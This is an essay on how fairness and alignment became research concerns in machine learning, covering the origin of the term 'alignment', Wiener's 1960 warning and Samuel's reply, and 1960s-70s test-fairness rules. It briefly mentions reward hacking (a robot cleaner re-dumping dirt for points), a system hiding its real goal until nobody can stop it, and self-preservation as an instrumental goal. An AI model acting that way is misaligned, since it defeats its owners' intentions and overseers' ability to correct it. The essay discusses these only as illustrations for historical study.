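# Histories of how fairness and alignment became concerns in machine learning

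## What these histories describe and who writes them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Courts, employers and welfare offices have used such programs to help make decisions about people, and some research groups have set out to build programs that can do almost anything a person can. Both developments worried people. Since about 2018, researchers, critics and journalists have written histories of those worries, covering when they began, who had them first, and why they grew into research fields with their own conferences and funders.

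### Fairness, accountability and alignment

Fairness, in machine learning, is the concern that a model's predictions or decisions treat people or groups unjustly. For example, a program that sorts job applications might mark women down. Amazon scrapped a résumé screener with a gender bias, a case the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan cites in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). Researchers often turn the concern into a statistical condition. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. ProPublica found that the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were flagged as high risk, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Equal false positive rates are one of many possible fairness conditions. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021)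 sorts these into individual fairness, under which similar people get similar treatment, and group fairness, under which groups have equal acceptance or error rates, and notes that some of the conditions cannot all hold at once. Some philosophers judge fairness without comparing people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, they consider an algorithm unfair if, for example, it is inaccurate or its workings are obscure.

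Accountability is the concern that someone should have to explain, justify and answer for what an automated system does. For example, a family might be told to repay its benefits when no official can say why or hear an appeal. In the Netherlands, the use of an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud led to a scandal, and the prime minister and his cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Narayanan treats the case as a lack of procedural protections, such as explanation and appeal. A program could make errors at the same rate for every group and still leave people with nobody to complain to.

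Alignment is the concern that an AI system should pursue the goals or values its makers or users intend. A common example is a robot cleaner that earns a point for every gram of dirt it sucks up, and learns to tip out its bin and clean up the same dirt again. This earns it more points but is not what its owner wanted. There is also the question of whose values should count. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) uses a definition in which the values may be those of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

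### How two communities got their names

The two research communities that took up these concerns are usually called "AI ethics" and "AI safety". People in AI ethics work mostly on present social harms, and fairness and accountability are among their core topics. People in AI safety work mostly on the failures of increasingly capable systems, and many of them see alignment as the central problem.

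Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, date the formal beginnings of AI ethics and AI safety to the mid-2010s. AI ethics soon had two conferences of its own, AIES, on AI, ethics and society, and FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which grew out of the FAT/ML workshops. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected papers to compare for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they found no peer-reviewed conference devoted to safety alone and had to gather much of the safety literature from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers.

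*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts how Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, admitted that until a few months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were near-synonyms. Then in March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. Researchers who studied the harms AI was already doing objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative ones. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, this exchange brought the tension between the AI ethics and AI safety communities to broader attention.

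The names for these camps are imprecise. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts them "for the sake of convenience" and adds that alignment is sometimes treated as a third camp and sometimes as part of one of the other two. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that if AI safety means preventing harm from AI, then it plainly includes work on bias and privacy, yet people in the field have often treated that work as marginal.

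### A shared chronology

Many accounts draw on the same small stock of events. The table leaves out causes, because causes are what the historians argue about.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1960 | The mathematician Norbert Wiener publishes "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" |
| 1965 | The statistician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines |
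| 1993 | Vernor Vinge publishes an essay on the coming "technological singularity" |
| 2000 | Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) |
| 2012 | Cynthia Dwork and colleagues publish a paper on algorithmic definitions of fairness |
| 2014 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* |
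| 2016 | ProPublica publishes its investigation of COMPAS |
| 2016 | Dario Amodei and colleagues publish "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" |
| 2018 | FAccT, then called FAT*, and AIES meet for the first time |
| 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a pause |
| 2026 | The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds a conference that draws researchers from both communities |

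Small disagreements over dates are common and mostly harmless. Good wrote his paper in 1965, but it formally came out in 1966; *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* dates the start of FAccT to 2017. The last row is too recent to appear in most of the histories. A more serious oddity is that four rows about powerful machines come before the first row about unfair ones. Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell's 2019 study of fairness in educational and employment tests would add fairness rows for the 1960s, so the gap may reflect what historians have counted as the same concern more than who worried first.

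### Who writes the histories, and why

Members of a field write insider histories, drawing largely on the field's own publications. One example is the chapter by Burden et al. on "AI existential safety", the effort to keep AI from posing risks on the scale of human extinction. They describe the field as "maturing from pure speculation into a rigorous, academic discipline". Researchers on AI risk stand to gain if readers accept this description, since it is easier to hire and raise money for an academic discipline than for speculation.

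Critics who write these histories suspect that the official story serves someone's interests. In The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, now an anthropologist at Leiden University, argues that technology companies promoted talk of ethics to avoid laws that would restrict their products. Ochigame had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group that Joichi Ito ran at the MIT Media Lab, and the evidence includes internal emails and private meetings that an outsider could hardly have known about. Some of it comes from a dispute that Ochigame lost, so the article is partly the losing side's account. In December 2018, Ochigame and colleagues urged Ito to leave the Partnership on AI, a body that five large companies had founded, but the lab stayed in. To Ochigame's credit, the article discloses this dispute, Ochigame's volunteer work for a prison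 abolition group, and the fact that Pierre Omidyar, a funder of the MIT initiative it criticizes, also funds The Intercept.

Quantitative studies rest on a corpus, a set of documents that researchers select for counting or reading. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship in conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that most collaborations stay within either the safety or the ethics community. They wrote for IASEAI, an association that exists to bring the two communities together, and they end by praising it and recommending joint conference tracks. A wide gap strengthens the case for both the association and the tracks. This does not mean they invented the gap, but it is a reason to check carefully how they sorted papers into "safety" and "ethics". Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, are more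 open than most about their commitments. They declare their position that AI cannot be safe while anti-Blackness goes unaddressed, and they say which results would count against their expectations.

Journalists depend on interviews, and so on whoever agrees to talk. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. A writer with that much access has a reason to protect it. Mallaby still concludes that competition has swept aside commitments to safety, according to the review in RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026). Karen Hao drew on a much wider circle for *Empire of AI* (2025), interviewing more than 260 people in or close to OpenAI, and argued that the company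 had come to resemble a colonial empire, as Big Think summarises it. Hao has a public cause to defend as well as the book, and spoke to Cadwalladr (2026) a year later, in *'It's not progress, and we can stop it'*, about a growing coalition of resistance to Silicon Valley.

The four kinds overlap. Ochigame was an insider of sorts. Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness, calls writing it "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment", and now criticises the movement from outside. A writer's stake suggests which parts of an account to check first, though it does not make the account false.

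### Precursor, transmission, anachronism, periodisation

A precursor is an earlier work that resembles a later idea, whether or not it influenced anyone. Transmission is a documented route, such as a citation, a teacher or a letter, by which the earlier idea reached later people. Someone who finds a precursor can easily assume transmission without evidence of such a route.

In 1960 Wiener warned that anyone who gives a machine a goal had better make certain it is "the purpose which we really desire", and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the concern behind alignment at least as far back as that warning. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, a long web chronology, Jonah Sinick remarked in 2013 on the likeness between Wiener's article and Yudkowsky's thinking, and in 2016 Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell cited Wiener as having stated the problem clearly. Sinick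 noted a resemblance, and the citation shows that two people in the field knew the article by 2016, but neither shows that Yudkowsky got the worry from Wiener in 2000. Influence is clearer in Vinge's 1993 essay, which draws heavily on Good. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the dangers of general AI at length in a 2004 book, and MIRI's blog later judged that he had probably got there independently.

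The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem called the habit of arranging such people into a line of forerunners "the virus of the precursor." According to *Georges Canguilhem and Historical Epistemology* (2024), he objected that the history of science is not a line along which the truth gradually emerges.

Anachronism is the related mistake of reading a later concept into a text whose author did not have it. Quentin Skinner's essay *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) gives the classic rule against it, which is that a historian may not describe what people were doing in terms they could not themselves have understood. The *Timeline* comes close to breaking this rule. Its first period runs "until 1950", describes the "discussion of AI safety" in those years as mostly fictional, and includes the legend of the Golem of Chełm, an artificial servant that grew huge and stopped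 obeying. Whoever told that story in the seventeenth century may well have meant it as a warning, but they were not discussing AI safety.

Periodisation is the division of a history into eras, with a start and turning points that the historian chooses. Burden et al. use three eras, with breaks at about 2000 and just after *Superintelligence* was published in 2014. The *Timeline* uses five, with breaks at 1950, 2000, 2013 and late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Both schemes are defensible. The first follows changes in how researchers argued, from speculation to formal reasoning to experiment, while the second gives more weight to organisations, money and public attention. Both place a break at or around 2000, the year the Singularity Institute was founded, which gives one small organisation a very large place in the history.

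### Word, idea, technique, community

Estimates of the age of algorithmic fairness range from about a decade to more than three centuries. Narayanan, writing in 2025, puts it at a little over ten years. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) gives its estimate in the title. Ochigame's article for The Intercept says that the field arguably started in 2012, the year of the Dwork paper, and that AI ethics "barely existed before 2017". Six weeks later, Ochigame's *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) traced the subject back to the seventeenth century.

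Most of the disagreement arises because writers date the origins of different things. A historian may trace a word, an idea, a technique or a community, and each needs its own evidence. Narayanan, for example, says explicitly that the movement is young and the idea much older.

Words are the easiest to search for but also the most likely to mislead. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) noted that "AI safety" named both an established group of safety engineers and a newer group concerned with smarter-than-human AI. The connotations of words also change. *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* recounts a meeting with a researcher who did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and reckons that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse. Ideas can exist under other names or none, so tracing one means interpreting texts, which risks anachronism.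 A technique, such as a formula for comparing error rates, gives stronger evidence because a historian can compare two formulas directly, though people in different fields may reach the same formula for different reasons. The evidence for a community is its meetings, co-authorships, jobs and funding, and on that evidence fairness in machine learning is young.

A historian first decides which concern to date, and then dates it. The next step is to test any claimed ancestor by asking whether the earlier people faced the same problem and whether anything passed from them to the later ones. A rival ancestor should get the same test, since a single candidate can look convincing just because it has no competition. The historian can then ask why researchers, companies and funders took up fairness and accountability when they did, and then ask the same about alignment. Counts of papers, collaborations,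 grants and events help to show how far each concern spread. The historian can use the explanations and the counts together to judge whether fairness and alignment have one history or two, but has to go back over the sources to see who kept them and whom they leave out before deciding how much of the story to believe.

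## Dating a concern: the case of "alignment"

The idea of alignment, the field that works on it and the name "alignment" date from different times. The idea is the oldest. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) traces related worries back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing spoke of thinking machines that would "outstrip our feeble powers" and "take control". The field had an organisation by 2000, when the Singularity Institute opened, but its founders spoke of "Friendly AI". In 2001, Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out the design features that he thought would make a machine benevolent. His colleagues settled on the name "alignment" only in late 2014.

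### Who named "AI alignment"

AI researchers were writing about "value alignment" by 2002. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Shachter (2002) began with the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) whose interests differ and whom the principal has no reason to trust. In their version, the principal is a user and the agent is technology that can perceive and do only a limited number of things, so the two represent the task differently. Shapiro and Shachter identified conditions that must hold before the user can trust such an agent, and proved that it is always possible to create them.

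In related work from 2003, *Adaptive Interfaces for Value-Driven Agents*, Shapiro and Gervasio planned to combine software agents that choose by a numerical measure of value with interfaces that adapt to the user, so that people could communicate their goals and preferences. A contributor to a 2004 AI symposium proposed, in nearly the modern wording, to align an agent's objective function (the quantity it tries to maximise) with human utility. This early work had little visible effect, and about two decades later the 2002 paper had only 18 citations.

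The word "alignment" came into steady use in the autumn of 2014, judging by what people published at the time. In November, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, contributed the essay *Of myths and moonshine* to a discussion on Edge.org. It called for intelligence "provably aligned with human values" and for work on the "value alignment problem" (Russell, 2014). The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, reproduced the passage. On 23 December, MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, issued a research agenda titled "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", according to its own list of revisions.

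Even published documents can be hard to date. One bibliography dates Russell's essay, a reply to the Edge discussion, to 14 November, but that may be the day the discussion opened. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), which answers other people in that discussion, is dated 18 November. MIRI renamed the agenda in July 2016, and one person looking for the origin of the term found only the later version and concluded that the original had vanished from the internet. MIRI has since posted a page of superseded versions so that people can check.

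MIRI's drafts narrow the date further. They still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. This evidence is weaker than a dated draft would normally be, because the drafts were internal and outsiders know the dates only from what Rob Bensinger of MIRI reported years later. Bensinger added that MIRI had earlier used phrases like "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers", so "aligned" was an ordinary adjective there before it became part of a name.

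Bensinger recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. He says MIRI dropped "value" from "value alignment" because it did not want people to think that getting a machine to learn values was the whole problem. His recollection is weaker evidence than a dated page, but it fits the dates. It also credits someone outside MIRI, which makes it seem less self-serving, although a link to a famous professor is flattering to MIRI too.

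The weakest evidence is a second-hand report. Someone who hosted Russell at an event asked him about the name of the problem, and wrote afterwards that Russell said he had not coined it. The report quotes neither the question nor Russell's answer. It also does not necessarily contradict Bensinger, because people often suggest terms they did not invent. Russell might have taken this one from the 2002 paper, a colleague or ordinary English.

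MIRI probably got the word "alignment" from Russell, whose essay is the earliest known public use of it as a name for the problem MIRI had in mind. It is not known who coined the term. Jha and colleagues give a later date, about 2016, but they are dating the exact phrase "AI alignment", and writers in 2014 used "value alignment" and "aligned AI".

### How the word spread and what it came to cover

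Yudkowsky adopted the term in 2015. Paul Christiano, another researcher on the problem, used it in 2016 but still preferred "AI control", which was also the name of his blog. By 2018 he had renamed the blog "AI Alignment". That April Rohin Shah launched a newsletter with "alignment" in its title, and in July the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, opened. University and company researchers began using the phrase that year. Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020, six months before Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out. A 2021 doctoral thesis, whose author also wrote *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, reported that "AI alignment" had become more popular than "AI safety" as a name for technical work on existential risk. Russell, meanwhile, had moved on to "provably beneficial AI" and then to "the control problem".

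The meaning of "alignment" changed as the word spread. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, by the same author, dates the main change to GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 only continued text, so to get "apple" translated into French, a user had to type a list of fruits with their translations and leave the last translation blank. Researchers used alignment techniques to make such models follow plain instructions, and many of them then began to use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what people want. The older sense was getting a machine to *want* to do what people want, and a machine that wants to may still fail because it does not know how.

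Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings now in circulation. The last column of the table gives a failure of each kind.

| Meaning | What people try to align | With what | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | A system's measurable behaviour | Its developers' intentions | A chatbot invents a fact |
| Social judiciousness | Systems as people actually use them | An outside moral or social standard | A recommender wins clicks, as designed, and polarises its users |
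| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, highly capable systems | Goals that do not lead to a takeover | A system hides its real goal until nobody can stop it |

These concerns can conflict. A company that stops its model from inventing facts makes it more reliable and less likely to spread misinformation. Someone worried about AI takeover may object that the company has also made a possibly misaligned system more competent.

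Sources also differ on whose values count. Russell wrote of "the values of the human race", in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. People in AI typically said they meant the user's values when a contributor to the political science blog Duck of Minerva pressed them. Hu (2026), in *Value Alignment*, a lecture for a Stanford course, offers students several readings: what we intend, what we prefer, what is in our best interest, and what is morally right. Hu includes the moral reading because the others leave out everyone except the user.

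The term "alignment" was already fairly broad when MIRI took it up, so outsiders did not simply dilute a precise term. Jha and colleagues place the earliest uses in discussions of highly advanced AI, but Russell wrote in his essay that the value alignment problem needed solving "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems" that operate among people. A historian who searches for "alignment" in papers from the 2020s will find a good deal of work unrelated to MIRI's problem, and will miss earlier work on that problem under other names.

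### What Wiener wrote in 1960

Even if the word "alignment" dates from 2014, the idea may be Norbert Wiener's. Berberich and Diepold (2018) write in *The Virtuous Machine* that he had "already described" the value alignment problem in 1960. They describe the problem as matching a machine's values to humans' complex values, which people can hardly put into words.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. His main example was a checkers program from IBM. The simplest game-playing programs give fixed weights to factors like lost pieces and mobility, and choose the move with the best total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, and changes its weights to those that would have corresponded best to winning. Wiener wrote that after 10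 to 20 hours of this, the IBM program could beat its programmer.

He then discussed speed. Machines act faster than people, who may not understand what a machine is doing until it has finished. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that the factory should have stopped six months earlier. In his military example, a machine would have to learn from war games because nobody can train it on real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing national survival.

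The sentence that people quote comes after these cases, and it is conditional. If we use a machine that we cannot interfere with, "because the action is so fast and irrevocable" that we lack the information to step in, then we had better be sure we have given it the purpose we really desire. Wiener saw nothing mystical in a machine with a purpose, since he and two colleagues had argued in 1943 that animals and machines can both pursue goals. In the 1960 article, the purpose is a production target or a rule for winning, and the desire it may fail to match belongs to a factory owner or a country. He treated the mismatch as a failure of communication between operator and machine, which is close to how Shapiro and Gervasio saw it in 2003.

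So the article contains a central part of the later idea, that a machine can do exactly what its instructions require and still ruin the person who gave them. Wiener did not, however, argue that human values are too complex to write down, which Berberich and Diepold include in the problem they credit him with. He worried that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off," but he did not describe a machine that resists being switched off because it could not then reach its goal. He asked that our understanding of machines keep pace with their performance, but proposed no research on giving them the right values.

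One passage comes closer to the fear of a takeover. Wiener compared intelligent machines to slaves, whom a master wants to be both clever and obedient, and wrote that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He added that as machines improve, the domination by machines that the novelist Samuel Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer". He did not explain how this would happen, and he expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level for a long time.

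### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer set.

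Wiener had attacked this very belief. It is a fair reply to his passage about slaves, which does suggest a machine with a mind of its own. But it does not answer his bottle factory example, in which the factory produces only what its owner asked for and the owner still goes bankrupt.

Samuel did not change his mind. In draft comments for an edition of Wiener's collected works, Samuel (1981) called the later Wiener's concern with automation "an almost paranoid obsession" and thought his fears largely unjustified. He preferred a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener had located the danger in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than in any independent will. Their exchange matters for dating the concern because a leading expert on machine learning read Wiener's warning, understood which assumption it challenged, and rejected it in print within months. A historian who quotes only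 Wiener gives the false impression that he was alone and ignored.

Samuel used the phrase "subsidiary intentions" to show why there was nothing to fear, so citing him as a forerunner of alignment would reverse his argument. He could be mistaken for one because the phrase sounds much like the "instrumental goals" that present-day writers on AI risk discuss. These are goals, such as staying in existence, that a machine would pursue because they help with its main goal.

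### Whether the later field got the idea from Wiener

Several traditions claim Wiener as an ancestor, each drawing on the part of his writing that resembles its own work. Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, credits him with foreseeing the social and ethical challenges of the computer age. *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* recalls that he often spoke of owners and managers using machines to eliminate or demean jobs, a concern about power that has little to do with misunderstood instructions. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) cites another piece he published in 1960, in which he wrote that the increasing complexity of machine programming raises "quasi-moral" questions and remarked on what people expect of a slave.

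For alignment, the documents show people citing Wiener after the field already existed. Russell put Wiener's sentence about purpose on a lecture slide headed "Value misalignment", with an ellipsis replacing the words about fast and irrevocable action. Those words gave Wiener's reason for thinking that nobody could step in. Without them, the sentence reads as a general warning about machines with the wrong goals, so it looks more like the modern problem than it did in 1960.

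The evidence that Wiener influenced the founders of the 2000s is weaker. Jonah Sinick's 2013 comparison of Wiener with Yudkowsky rests on resemblance alone. Shared fables are also weak evidence, because anyone can pick up those stories in childhood. Russell used the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas in 2014 to illustrate that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and Wiener had used a genie and the sorcerer's apprentice for the same purpose. Yudkowsky may still have met Wiener's argument, perhaps in the later book *God and Golem, Inc.*, in which Wiener returned to machines and human purposes. A search for citations of the *Science* article alone would not reveal that influence.

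### Telling resemblance from influence

The same questions apply to any supposed ancestor. The example below uses the 2002 paper on user-agent value alignment as the supposed ancestor and Russell's 2014 essay as the descendant.

1. **Do the two texts address the same problem?** Partly. Both concern a machine whose values differ from those of the people it serves, but Shapiro and Shachter wrote about a user who needs to trust a device, and Russell also had the fate of the species in mind.
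2. **Could both have drawn on a common source?** Yes. Economists had long talked of aligning an agent's incentives with a principal's interests, so two AI researchers could easily have reached for the same word.
3. **Do they share anything peculiar?** An odd example or a copied mistake is better evidence than a general idea, because two people are unlikely to hit on it separately. The phrase "value alignment" is somewhat unusual, though hardly unusual enough to settle the matter.
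4. **Is there a route, and does it predate the later text?** The 2002 paper came out through AAAI, the main American association for AI research, so Russell had every opportunity to see it. Opportunity does not show that he did. A citation, a letter or a note from before November 2014 would be much better evidence, whereas a citation from 2020 would show only that he knew of the paper by then.

The 2002 paper may have influenced Russell, but this is so far unproven. If he remembered reading it, influence would be likely, and a dated note would come close to proving it.

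## Testing a claimed ancestor: fairness in educational and employment tests

Fairness in machine learning also has a claimed ancestor, the study of bias in school and job tests during the 1960s and 1970s. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) sets out the case. Hutchinson and Mitchell both worked at Google and presented the study at FAccT, so they wrote as machine learning researchers looking at testing from outside. They wanted their colleagues to avoid the older field's fate, which gave them a reason to tell its story as a rise and fall.

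Their evidence is mostly published: journal articles, technical reports from testing organisations, legal commentary, and a retrospective that one participant co-wrote in 2001. They cite no private letters or interviews with the testing researchers. These sources are good evidence of what people proposed and when, but weaker evidence of why they stopped.

Hutchinson and Mitchell match the parts of a test to the parts of a machine learning model. A test question corresponds to a feature, or input, of the model, and a person's answer corresponds to the value of that feature. Marking the test is like running a very simple model that adds up the answers, perhaps giving some more weight than others. The test score is the model's output, and the outcome the score should predict, such as college grades or success in a job, is the target.

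The match is close at the point of selection, because the fairness formulas use only a score, an outcome and a group. It is looser earlier on, since a psychologist writes a question to measure a particular ability, whereas a lender may give a model whatever data it has. Cheng (2026), in *Fairness Issues and Evaluation in Psychometrics and AI/ML*, has since extended the comparison to the whole testing process. Suk (2026), in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, considers that version more far-reaching than earlier ones.

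### From the Civil Rights Act to the 1976 journal issue

Hutchinson and Mitchell begin with the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI barred bodies that receive federal money, including universities, from discriminating by race, colour or national origin. Title VII barred employers from discriminating on those grounds or by religion or sex. People soon asked whether the tests that colleges and employers used broke the new law. Geisinger, writing from within the testing field in *The History of Bias Assessment in Educational and Psychological Testing*, also starts the history in the early 1960s, so the date does not depend on machine-learning researchers looking for precursors to their own work.

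In 1964 an examiner for the Illinois Fair Employment Practices Commission found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a Black applicant, because its five-minute screening test made no allowance for inequality between groups. The Illinois Supreme Court then found that Myart had actually passed the test, and declined to rule on whether the test was fair.

In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) gave the first quantitative definition of test bias and applied it to the SAT, a college admissions test produced by her employer, the Educational Testing Service (ETS). She compared Black and white students at three integrated colleges, identifying their race from admissions records, class photographs and a list kept by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. At the two eastern colleges, she found no significant difference between the groups in how scores predicted grades. At the third, in the southwest,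 the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned, so by her definition it was slightly biased in their favour. The result was convenient for ETS, but larger studies later found the same pattern. Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the SAT may still have been biased against Black students, but less so than the grades.

Critics of testing went beyond asking for a better formula and called for moratoriums. The Association of Black Psychologists sought one on standardised tests in 1969, and the NAACP demanded one in 1974 for any test that had not been corrected for cultural bias. Defenders of tests worried that alternatives such as interviews would introduce more subjective bias. Employers also faced more legal risk after the 1971 case *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, which allowed challenges to employment practices that harmed protected groups, whether or not the employer intended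 the harm (Camilli, 2006, *Test fairness*).

Researchers proposed several rival definitions of test fairness from 1971 onwards. An ETS memorandum, Flaugher (1973), *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection*, explained four of them in non-technical language, under the names of Cleary, Cole, Thorndike and Darlington. The memorandum helps to defend Hutchinson and Mitchell against a charge of anachronism, because it shows that people at the time already saw these definitions as competing answers to one question. In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted a whole issue to the subject.

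### The rules and their modern names

Under Cleary's rule, a test is biased if predictions based on its scores are consistently too high or too low for one group. The predictions come from a single straight line fitted to everyone's scores and outcomes. If the line predicts a grade average of 2.5 for people with a certain score, but members of one group with that score average 2.8, the test is biased against that group. The nearest modern condition is sufficiency, which holds when, once a person's score is known, their group provides no further information about the likely outcome.

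Also in 1966, Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination in hiring as occurring when people with equal chances of succeeding at a job have unequal chances of being hired for it. Hutchinson and Mitchell match this definition to individual fairness, as in the 2012 Dwork paper. Guion saw that the definition was hard to apply, because an employer can observe whether a person succeeds after hiring them, but nobody can observe that person's probability of success beforehand.

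Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still shut out capable people. He proposed selecting people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. Under this rule, if half of one group and four-fifths of another would succeed, a college should select from them at rates in the ratio 5 to 8.

Nancy Cole, a researcher at the American College Testing Program, took up the same complaint in *Bias in Selection* (1973). She proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. To show how much the choice of rule matters, she described a hypothetical college with 100 places, 100 minority applicants and 400 majority applicants. A single line predicts grades from test scores equally well for both groups, so the test passes Cleary's check. But the minority group's average is one standard deviation lower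 on the test and only half a standard deviation lower on grades. About 31% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants would succeed.

| Rule the college follows | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted grades (Cleary) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Selection in proportion to success (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal chance for those who would succeed (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |

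In 1973 Robert Linn described another rule, that the people selected should be equally likely to succeed whichever group they come from, but he did not recommend it. Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick paired several of these rules with their converses in the long article that opened the 1976 journal issue, but they did not recommend the pairs either. The table lists each rule with the modern name Hutchinson and Mitchell give it.

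| Rule | What must hold for every group | Modern name |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary, 1966 | Predictions are not consistently too high or too low | Close to sufficiency |
| Thorndike, 1971 | The number selected, divided by the number who would succeed, is the same | None |
| Cole, 1973 | The same share of those who would succeed are selected | Equality of opportunity |
| Linn, 1973 | The same share of those selected succeed | Predictive parity |
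| Petersen and Novick, 1976: "conditional probability and its converse" | Cole's rule holds, and the same share of those who would fail are rejected | Equalized odds, or separation |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976: "equal probability and its converse" | Linn's rule holds, and the same share of those rejected would have failed | Sufficiency |

Matching old rules to modern names takes judgement, and specialists sometimes disagree. Hutchinson and Mitchell found no modern counterpart for Thorndike's rule, but *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) calls it a weak variant of calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same chance of the outcome in every group. One passage in Hutchinson and Mitchell's 2019 study also wrongly gives "sufficiency" as another name for equalized odds, though a later table correctly gives "separation".

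Cleary treated fairness as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn treated it as a property of how someone uses the test. Hutchinson and Mitchell connect Cleary's view to her job at ETS. She could not know in advance who would take the test or how many places each college would have, so she had reason to look for a standard that held at any pass mark.

### Darlington's four formulas

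These rules are hard to compare because each measures something different. In 1971 Richard Darlington put several in a common form by writing each as a formula for the correlation between group and test score that a fair test should have. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together.

Suppose the correlation between group and outcome is 0.2, so that one group does somewhat better in college, and the correlation between test and outcome is 0.5.

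| Formula for the group–test correlation | Result | What it expresses |
|---|---|---|
| Group–outcome correlation ÷ test–outcome correlation | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4 | Cleary's rule |
| Group–outcome correlation | 0.2 | Thorndike's rule |
| Group–outcome correlation × test–outcome correlation | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 | Group has no direct effect on the score once the outcome is taken into account |
| Zero | 0 | Scores do not vary with group, as in modern demographic parity |

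A test whose scores have a correlation of 0.4 with group is therefore fair by Cleary's rule and unfair by the other three. Oddly, Cleary's rule also allows a worse test to differ more between groups and still count as fair. If the correlation between test and outcome fell to 0.25, the permitted correlation with group would rise to 0.8. Below 0.2, the formula gives a number greater than 1, which no correlation can reach, so no test can be fair by this rule. Under the rule that multiplies the correlations, a worse test must instead differ less between groups to count as fair.

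The first three rows would all give 0.2 if the test predicted the outcome perfectly, and all give zero if group and outcome were uncorrelated. Darlington used this to show that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules are incompatible in every other case. Thorndike's figure always falls between those above and below it, but Darlington doubted that a middle position would settle anything and warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

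Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the formulas match the modern definitions exactly only when the variables follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Darlington did not mention this condition, and real test scores and grades may not meet it.

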